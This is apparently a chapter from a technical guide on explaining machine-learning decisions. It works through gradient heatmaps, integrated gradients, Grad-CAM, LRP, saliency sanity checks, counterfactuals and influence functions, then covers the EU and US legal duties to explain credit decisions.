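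|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and the output explained | Example credit model; the risk of 0.70, not the refusal |
| R2 | Features, grouping and display | Missed payment and high debt, ungrouped, with signs |
| R3 | Baseline | Whole population: 20% with a missed payment, 50% with high debt |
| R4 | Meaning of absence | Marginal; conditional would agree because the features are independent |
| R5 | Subsets or samples used | All four subsets |
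| R6 | Axioms satisfied | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy, linearity |
| R7 | Approximation and randomness | None |
| R8 | Sanity check | Scores change when the model's coefficients change |
| R9 | Faithfulness and stability | Adding either bar alone to 0.22 overshoots the matching average risk by 0.06; with low debt, the missed payment's score would be 0.22 instead of 0.34 |
| R10 | Known weaknesses | The interaction of 0.30 does not appear |

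Most of these entries take a few words, and software could fill in several. R10 is probably the most useful to a reader, because only it reveals the missing interaction.

Sarpong and Commey's own credit example shows that a completed checklist should still be read critically. The checklist covers a TreeSHAP explanation of a model with 14 columns, using a baseline of 1,000 records from the training data, and it lists no sampling error under R7. That is true of the algorithm, which is exact for those 1,000 records, but the scores would change slightly if the lender drew another 1,000 from a larger file. The stored baseline should therefore be the records themselves, not just a description of where they came from.

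## Making heatmaps from a neural network's gradients

A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. Sampling Shapley values for it means adding the pixels one at a time, which takes 10,000 runs of the network for a single random order. Explanations of image networks therefore often use gradients instead. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can compute a gradient for every pixel in one backward pass from the output.

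### The gradient as local sensitivity

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output f changes when only feature i changes. For an image classifier, f is usually the score for one class before the network converts its scores to probabilities. Colouring each pixel by the size of its gradient gives the simplest heatmap, often called a saliency map.

Montavon and colleagues square the gradients and point out that the squares add up to a measure of how fast the output is changing, not to the output itself. For a car detector, such a map shows what would make the image more or less like a car, rather than what makes it a car.

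The example credit model shows the difference if A and B can vary continuously. At the refused applicant's record, the gradient is 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 for the missed payment and 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 for the debt. They sum to 0.90 instead of 0.60 because the gradient counts the interaction twice, as LIME does with a very narrow kernel.

Gradients can also be far too small to reflect an input's effect. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals min(x, 1). Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but at x = 2 the function is flat and the gradient is 0, a problem called saturation. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, still gives 0. In a photograph, the pixels that raised a class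 score to its plateau can have gradients near zero, so irrelevant pixels stand out instead.

A third problem is that gradients can change abruptly when the input changes only slightly. Montavon and colleagues use max(x₁, x₂) as a test case. At (3, 2.99), gradient times input assigns 3 to the first feature and 0 to the second. At (2.99, 3), it assigns 0 to the first and 3 to the second, although the output is the same. A large network contains many such switches, which is one reason raw gradient maps look speckled.

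### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The score for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For min(x, 1) at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

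In practice, the software makes a series of blends of the baseline (often a black image) and the input, computes the gradient at each blend, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. The method needs a differentiable model and a baseline, but no access to individual layers. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. This property is called "completeness" and is the same as the efficiency axiom.

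That sum also reveals one kind of error, which is using too few steps. With only five blends, at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the example gets a score of 0.8, which is 0.2 too low. Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number of steps between 20 and 300, while *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) recommends 50 to 200.

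For the refused applicant, with a clean record as the baseline, integrated gradients gives 0.35 for the missed payment and 0.25 for the debt, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods can also give different results. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole increase of 1 to x₁, whereas Shapley values split it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

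Under this formula, any pixel that matches the baseline gets a score of exactly zero, so with a black baseline the black stripes of a zebra never show up in the heatmap, however much the network depends on them. Saturation can also return along the path, where long stretches in which the output barely changes contribute little except noise. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) proposes computing the attributions on the part of the path where the model makes its decision.

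### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations showing where the filter responded. *Grad-CAM* (2016) explains a class score S in four steps, using the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels.

1. Run the network on the image and keep the last layer's feature maps, Aᵏ.
2. Compute the gradient of S with respect to every cell of every map, and average it over each map to get one weight per map, αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Z is the number of cells.
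3. Add up the maps using these weights and replace negative totals with zero: ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ).
4. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image.

Suppose one feature map has a 4 in its top-left cell and a weight of 0.5, while another has a 3 in its bottom-right cell and a weight of −1. All other cells are 0. The weighted sum is +2 at the top left and −3 at the bottom right. Step 3 turns the −3 into 0, so the heatmap omits the largest effect in the grid, which counted against the class.

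Grad-CAM needs a suitable layer and access to that layer's activations and gradients. Its scores don't add up to the class score or to any other quantity of interest. When gradients vanish, it can also miss an important feature, according to the 2022 paper on Riemann-Stieltjes integration. But it takes only one backward pass, and its map is specific to the chosen class.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

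Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score, called relevance, and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. Montavon and colleagues compare this to current in an electrical circuit: whatever flows into a unit must flow out again. One common rule gives unit j in the lower layer

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ ] Rₖ

where aⱼ is the unit's activation, wⱼₖ⁺ is its weight towards unit k if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and Rₖ is the relevance that unit k received. To apply it, the software adds up the positive contributions to each upper unit, divides that unit's relevance by the total, sends the result back through the positive weights and multiplies by the lower activations.

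Other rules also pass back negative relevance. Suppose an output unit has three inputs, each equal to 1, and weights of 3, 1 and −1, so its output is 3.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive contributions only (α = 1, β = 0) | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 3 |
| Positive relevance doubled, offset by negative (α = 2, β = 1) | 4.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

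Another version, ε-LRP, also gives the last row for ReLU networks without constant terms. All three rows conserve the output but differ on whether the third input had no effect, a small one or a large one, so conservation is weak evidence that a heatmap is right.

LRP needs the weights and activations of every layer, and someone has to choose a rule for each layer. Montavon and colleagues advise switching from the first rule to the second if heatmaps look too diffuse, so the choice depends partly on how the heatmap looks. To choose among a larger set of rules, they suggest a deletion test, which measures how fast the output falls as the highest-scoring parts of the input are removed.

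Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks whose outputs are identical for every input. This matters more to a reader who wants to understand the function the network computes than to one who wants to know how this particular network computes it.

| Method | Needs from the model | What the scores conserve |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One backward pass | Nothing (their squares add up to the squared length of the gradient) |
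| Integrated gradients | Gradients at 20 to 300 points, and a baseline | Output minus baseline output |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients at a convolutional layer | Nothing |
| LRP | Weights and activations at every layer, and a rule for each | The output, under a conserving rule |

### From scores to a picture

Drawing the scores as a heatmap reduces them again. Suppose five patches of an image have scores of +8, +2, +1, −1 and −6. The table gives the colour intensity of each patch under five common treatments. An intensity of 1 is the strongest colour, and a minus sign means a second colour.

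| Treatment | +8 | +2 | +1 | −1 | −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep signs, divide by the largest | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.13 | −0.75 |
| Take absolute values | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Discard negative scores | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Stretch from lowest to highest | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Clip at ±2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

Taking absolute values makes the last patch look like the second-best evidence for the class, when it is the strongest evidence against the class. Discarding negative scores hides that patch. Stretching gives a patch with no effect an intensity of 0.43, so the viewer can't tell where zero is. Clipping helps when one extreme pixel would otherwise leave the rest of the picture blank, but here it makes the second patch look as important as the first.

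All five treatments also remove the overall size of the scores. If every score were a thousand times smaller and the clipping limit were reduced to match, the picture would be the same, so a heatmap for a near-zero class score can look as vivid as one for a confident prediction.

Enlarging a Grad-CAM heatmap to the size of the original photograph makes it look more detailed than it is. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a final grid of 7 by 7. Grad-CAM calculates only 49 values from that grid, and the software interpolates between them to colour all 50,176 pixels. This produces smooth blobs whose outlines don't show where the relevant object ends.

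Smoothing can change what a heatmap measures as well as how it looks. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the resulting maps, which removes much of the speckle. The gradient of min(x, 1) is 0 at x = 2, but normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 takes x below 1, where the gradient is 1, in about 16% of copies, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it gives about 0.02. Blurring a finished map has a different effect, because it cancels neighbouring positive and negative scores.

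Even a carefully drawn heatmap that shows which part of an image mattered doesn't show what about that part was important. A bright patch on a dog's ear could reflect the ear's shape, colour or texture. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates explanations that locate regions from those that name concepts.

### Scrambling the network

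If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, in stages from the output layer down, and compared the heatmaps at each stage with the originals. As part of the same test, they also randomised single layers on their own. The networks included Inception v3, a large photograph classifier that they randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

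In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can do no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, gave almost the same picture however much of the network was randomised. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The bird was still visible in its maps after several stages of randomisation, but randomisation disrupted the signs of the scores, so the rank correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately.

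The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues attributed the resemblance to convolution. In a network with one small filter, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby ReLU units are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges show up even if the filter is random. A person who expects to see a bird's outline may then take these edges as evidence that the network recognises birds.

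### Objections to the test

The first reply predates the main paper. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, responded to a workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They blamed the comparison rather than the method. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline they score zero for any network. Sharing that many zeros makes two sets of absolute scores look alike. Even when two random sets shared only half their entries, their rank correlation exceeded 0.8.

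When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the original and new heatmaps dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they scrambled the output layer. It stayed at about 0.4 because integrated gradients multiplies both heatmaps by the same image. When they kept the signs of the pixel scores, the correlation fell to zero. The later paper reported both signed and unsigned results, so its conclusion about integrated gradients was mixed.

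Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had decided some of the sanity checks' results. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, the heatmaps for both a trained and a random network may highlight it, and for the trained network that is correct. They built tasks where the two heatmaps should differ. In one, each image paired an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one.

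*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) makes two further objections. First, a method can improve its result by producing noisier heatmaps, because the test used SSIM, a measure of image similarity that is very low for two unrelated random maps. Second, scrambling from the top leaves much of the network working. If the intact lower layers ignore a patch of lake, the random layers above them can't make it affect the output, so a faithful heatmap should leave the patch dark before and after scrambling.

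Strong activations tend to survive scrambling too. Binder and colleagues derived the probability that weakly active channels overtake strongly active ones under random weights. For two equally large groups, one ten times as active as the other, their formula gives about 3%. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around a scrambled layer unchanged.

Guided backpropagation and LRP did poorly in the scrambling test, but they clearly beat several gradient methods when Binder and colleagues covered the highest-scoring regions and measured the effect on the output. Binder and colleagues concluded that the scrambling test can show whether a heatmap depends on the weights at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. Several of them had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result, as Sundararajan and Taly did. But the arguments about noise and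 intact layers don't depend on favouring LRP.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test to meet these objections. Their Smooth version scrambles from the bottom up and averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. Their Efficient version scrambles the whole network and, instead of comparing maps, measures how much the scores' entropy rises. Entropy measures how evenly the scores spread over a histogram.

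The rankings changed considerably, and guided backpropagation moved above plain gradients in the Efficient version. Every method responded to scrambling to some degree, so all passed the yes-or-no test. But the revised test is also imperfect because in some settings it ranked Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or ε-LRP slightly below random scores.

### The test in 2026

Researchers still use the scrambling test, though most acknowledge that it has limits. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic. Sarpong and Commey list failed sanity checks among the common problems they trace to a method's assumptions. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, but keeps a rank correlation of absolute scores. This answers the criticism only partly, because noise also lowers rank correlations.

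Whether a heatmap appears to fail a scrambling test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a built-in heatmap whose cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963 after full scrambling, which would suggest failure, but whose top 10% of patches overlapped with the original's by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores. For example, the scores (5, 4, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 4, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 although their maximums are at opposite ends.

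*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease detection, shows how the order of scrambling matters. It used 40 images from four apple classes.

| Layers scrambled | Grad-CAM, correlation with original | SmoothGrad, correlation with original |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails. The first two rows support that conclusion, but the lower layers are still intact there and could legitimately keep a heatmap stable. When the whole network is scrambled, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM have similar results. These figures justify caution about SmoothGrad maps but don't establish that Grad-CAM is more faithful.

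A better design also compares the maps with the input. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather-forecasting model, scrambles the weights with five random seeds. Three of its four paired tests compare the trained map with the random map, the trained map with the input, and the random map with the input. For each pair, it computes one correlation between the values and another between the rankings. If the correlations are high for all three pairs, the heatmap is probably mostly a copy of the input.

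### Producing and checking a heatmap

The following procedure takes these problems into account.

1. Write down the model version and the exact output to explain, such as the score for "fireboat" before conversion to a probability.
2. Choose the method by the question. Use the gradient for the effect of small changes, integrated gradients for the difference from a stated baseline, Grad-CAM for a rough location, and LRP when the layers are accessible and the rules are fixed in advance. Record the baseline, layer or rules.
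3. For integrated gradients and LRP, compare the sum of the scores with the quantity they should conserve. If integrated gradients falls short, add steps. Repeat the calculation with a second baseline to see which regions depend on that choice.
4. Draw the unprocessed scores first, with two colours meeting at zero, one scale for all images and Grad-CAM's cells left as visible squares. Print the sum of the scores beside the picture. Put any smoothed or clipped version next to this one instead of replacing it.
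5. Make a heatmap for a different class. If it looks the same, the picture can't explain why the network chose one class over the other.
6. Scramble all the weights with at least five seeds and make the three comparisons with the trained map, the random map and the input, over many images. Keep the signs, leave out pixels that score zero by construction, and use both a rank correlation and the overlap of the top 10%. Reject a method whose maps barely change, but don't rank the others by this result.
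7. Run a deletion test on the maps that remain. If one of them suggests a shortcut, group the heatmaps of many images to find out how common it is before retraining the model.

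## Explaining a decision by other cases, and the reasons the law requires

Attribution scores and heatmaps show how much each part of a single input contributed to the output. Other methods explain the output by comparison with other cases. A counterfactual explanation describes a slightly different input that would have got a different decision. An influence function finds the training cases that contributed most to the output. Counterfactuals suit people who want to contest or reverse a decision, and the EU's highest court has suggested that this kind of information may be enough to meet a credit scorer's duty to explain.

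### Searching for a nearby input

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat the search as an optimisation problem with two competing aims. The altered input x′ should stay close to the original x, and the model's output for x′ should reach the desired value. For the example credit model, which refuses anyone whose risk f exceeds 0.25, one can write this as minimising

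d(x, x′) + λ × max(0, f(x′) − 0.25)²

where d is a distance and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a risk above the cut-off. A common choice for d divides the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data, so that euros and years are on one scale, and adds up the absolute results. Adding absolute changes instead of squares tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

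The refused applicant has only three possible alternatives, so the search can try them all.

| Altered record | Features changed | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, high debt | 1 | 0.20 | accept |
| Missed payment, low debt | 1 | 0.30 | refuse |
| No missed payment, low debt | 2 | 0.10 | accept |

If each change counts as a distance of 1, the first row is the best counterfactual, provided λ is large enough. The unchanged record has a loss of 0.45² × λ, or about 0.20λ, so with λ below about 5 the search just returns the original application. Software therefore usually raises λ until the decision changes.

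A counterfactual can be close to x and still be implausible. A search over an image's pixels may find an adversarial perturbation, a change too small to see that alters the label. A search over loan data may return a 19-year-old with 15 years in the same job. To keep x′ plausible, one can penalise distance from real records or pick x′ from those records. This usually puts x′ further from x, so the applicant has to change more.

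Removing the missed payment lowers the refused applicant's risk by 0.50, and removing the high debt lowers it by 0.40. Their Shapley values, with a clean record as the baseline, were smaller, at 0.35 for the missed payment and 0.25 for the debt. An applicant who subtracted the debt's 0.25 from 0.70 would expect a risk of 0.45 after paying off the debt, but the model would give 0.30. The Shapley values for the risk also don't depend on the cut-off. If the lender raised its cut-off to 0.35, clearing the debt would be enough for approval, but every bar in the chart would stay the same.

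### Several counterfactuals instead of one

With that higher cut-off, the applicant would have two ways to qualify and might find one much easier than the other. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, search for several counterfactuals at once and favour varied sets. They measure variety by the determinant of a matrix of pairwise similarities, where the similarity of two counterfactuals is 1/(1 + the distance between them).

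For a set of two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus their squared similarity, so an identical pair scores 0. "Remove the missed payment" and "remove both problems" are one change apart and score 0.75, while "remove the missed payment" and "remove the debt" are two changes apart and score 0.89. The search would rank the last pair highest, which gives the applicant a real choice.

With the actual cut-off of 0.25, only the first two alternatives are approved, and the second is just the first with an unnecessary change added. Asking for more counterfactuals therefore doesn't guarantee more options. It also makes the explanation longer and reveals more about the model's decision boundary.

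### From a changed input to an action

"Without the missed payment, you would have the loan" is true of the model, but the applicant can't go back and make the payment. They can ask the lender to correct the record if it is wrong, or wait until the entry expires. They can also pay off debt, but that isn't enough to get the loan.

Software can build in such limits by freezing some features and letting others, such as age, change in only one direction. If it freezes the missed payment, no remaining alternative gets approval. The lender should then tell the applicant that nothing they can do now will get them this loan. That is more useful than a counterfactual they can't act on, but a search without these limits wouldn't reveal this.

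Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that feature changes often don't correspond to actions. One action can alter several features. For example, moving to a better-paid job raises an applicant's income but resets their time with the employer to zero, and the second effect may cancel the first. Two changes that look equally large in the data may also take very different amounts of effort for different people.

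Advice about actions therefore depends on assumptions about cause and effect in the applicant's life, which the model doesn't contain. It also depends on the lender keeping the same model and cut-off until the applicant returns. An explanation alone doesn't commit the lender to do so, but a lender that wants people to rely on its advice could promise to honour it for a fixed period.

### Finding the training cases behind an output

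An influence function starts from the training data. The question is how an output would change if one training case had been missing. The exact answer requires retraining the model without that case, and then repeating this for every other case. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an approximation from statistics that avoids the retraining. When case z is removed from n training cases, the output f for input x changes by about

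(1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's error on case z with respect to the model's parameters, and it describes how z influenced them during training. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the other cases constrain the parameters. ∇f(x) converts the resulting shift in the parameters into a change in this output.

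Suppose the lender based the figure of 0.70 on ten past customers with both problems, seven of whom failed to repay, and estimated the risk of the other three kinds of applicant separately.

| Cases removed | Risk by the approximation | Risk after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One customer who failed to repay | 0.67 | 0.667 |
| One customer who repaid | 0.77 | 0.778 |
| All seven who failed to repay | 0.49 | 0 |

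The approximation works well for removing one case but badly for removing all seven, because it adds up seven small effects as if each removal left the others' effects unchanged. The seven customers have identical influence, so the method gives no basis for choosing which of them to show the applicant. Customers without both problems have no influence on this prediction.

This differs from a similarity search, which compares activation vectors and returns the training cases whose vectors are closest to the new case's. A similarity search takes much less computation because the vectors can be stored in advance, but a similar case may have had little effect on training. An unusual case with a large error can influence many unrelated predictions. This is probably one reason the insurer that tried to show drivers the past customers behind their premiums kept getting the same few outliers.

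For a network with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues (2023) replaced it with a structured approximation for each layer and applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They still needed a gradient for every training passage they considered, so they searched only part of the training data. In the larger models, the most influential passages tended to resemble the model's output more in ideas than in exact words. But influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases in a passage.

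For large networks, the formula's results also often match retraining poorly, as Bae and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. The results more closely match what happens when one adjusts the finished network to remove a case while keeping its other outputs close to what they were. That is still a meaningful experiment, but it doesn't establish what the model would have learned from scratch without the case.

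In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang and colleagues (2024) searched the full training data of a language model with 8 billion parameters, over 160 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Their gradient-based method was better than keyword search at finding passages that affected the model's predictions, but worse at finding passages that stated the fact in question. Keyword search is therefore more useful to someone who wants a citation for a model's answer, and the gradient-based method to an engineer looking for the cause of the answer.

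Li and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They found that influence functions mostly performed poorly in tasks such as finding the harmful examples in a model's fine-tuning data, and that comparing the model's internal representations worked better. On this evidence, influence scores for large models can suggest which training records to inspect, but they aren't reliable enough to justify telling a person that a particular record caused a decision.

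### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 adds safeguards for most such decisions, including the right to contest them.

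The meaning of "meaningful information" was open to dispute until the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score indicating very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had led to her being treated as not creditworthy. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check this information.

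The judgment gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let the person understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement. The company must provide the explanation even if its model is complicated.

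For profiling like CK's, the Court of Justice added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment doesn't require one or guarantee that it will be enough. For the refused applicant, an explanation that mentioned only the missed payment would also omit the lender's use of their debt. A safer explanation would name both features and give the risk without each.

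The judges also ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. Austria couldn't keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The same procedure would apply to a lender that wanted to justify a refusal by showing similar past customers.

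The EU's AI Act adds a second right, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation using the system must provide this explanation, even if it bought the system from a vendor and can't see inside it.

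Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that this could leave Article 86 secondary to the GDPR. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, wants explanations under Article 86 to let people challenge decisions effectively.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. An amendment that July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main obligations attached to them, to 2 December 2027, but did not postpone Article 86. Until the classification rules apply, companies can argue that no system is legally "high-risk", so the right may have little practical effect. Systems already in use by 2 December 2027 will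 generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### American adverse action notices

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons in an adverse action notice. This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the detailed rules are in Regulation B. The duty applies whether a person, a simple scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

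In its official interpretation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau doesn't fix the number of reasons a lender must give, but considers more than four unlikely to help. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Conditional Shapley values are hard to reconcile with this requirement because they can attribute part of a decision to a feature the model never received. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice that listed "missed payment" and "high debt" could therefore comply without revealing that only the missed payment decided the outcome.

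*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two methods that the official interpretation offers as examples. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants. Both methods are straightforward for a scorecard, which gives each factor its own points. With the example credit model, the lender would first need a way to divide the 0.30 interaction.

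Lenders must still give these notices despite recent deregulation. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2022 and 2023 circulars, which stressed that lenders using complex algorithms also had to give accurate reasons, along with much other guidance. The underlying statute and official interpretation did not change. Under the version of Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026, lenders no longer face claims based on the "effects test", which could make a practice unlawful because of its unequal effect on different groups. The other changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern special-purpose credit programmes and the discouragement of applicants.

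| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | An intelligible account of the procedure and principles applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on output from most Annex III high-risk systems, including where a person decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit and certain other unfavourable credit decisions, by any method | The principal reasons |

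### How one bank proposed to choose the reasons

Shanklin and colleagues examine a three-step procedure for writing these notices. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed the procedure, and the bank later filed a patent application for it.

1. Group related features into factors that make sense to an applicant, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Compare the applicant with an approved reference profile, and divide the difference in log-odds among the factors by Shapley values.
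3. Name the factors with the largest values in the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote this procedure as a test of faithfulness to find out what counts as a good notice under it. The test switches groups of the applicant's factors to the reference values and records how far the score falls each time. It then measures how well those falls correlate with the share of the notice's named factors that each group contains. If the groups are weighted as in KernelSHAP, the test ranks notices of equal length exactly as the bank's procedure does. This makes the bank's choices explicit, so one can ask whether the purpose of the notice supports them.

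Shanklin and colleagues concentrate on two of these choices. They see good reasons to use a reference profile tied to the approval standard, preferably close to the cut-off. The lender has to explain in the notice why it refused instead of approving, one of the regulation's examples uses applicants who only just passed, and applicants need to learn where they fell short. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but the example in the original proposal used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

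The choice of reference changes the notice for the refused applicant. With a clean record as the reference, the missed payment accounts for 1.79 of the difference in log-odds and the debt for 1.25, so a notice with room for two reasons would list both. If the reference is instead the approved record closest to the cut-off, which has high debt but no missed payment, the missed payment accounts for the whole difference of 2.23, and the notice would list only that. The second notice fits the decision better, because the lender would have refused this applicant even without the debt.

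Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether Shapley values should be used to rank factors that interact. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
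|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking by the last column doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would attribute none of it to either factor, although together they explain all of it. Shapley values would split the penalty between them. Shanklin and colleagues therefore conclude that the bank needs a further argument for its ranking, but they don't offer a replacement. A lender could reduce the risk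 of hiding an error by running both rankings and reviewing the cases where they give different factors.

### Are these explanations adequate?

The best argument for counterfactuals is that one can check them. A single query to the model can test the claim that the applicant's risk would be 0.20 without the missed payment, whereas a Shapley value of 0.35 doesn't correspond to any single output. Counterfactuals also answer the contrastive question people tend to ask, why the model gave this outcome rather than another, and can do so without revealing the whole model. Someone who believes their record is wrong may only need to know that a particular entry decided the outcome to contest it.

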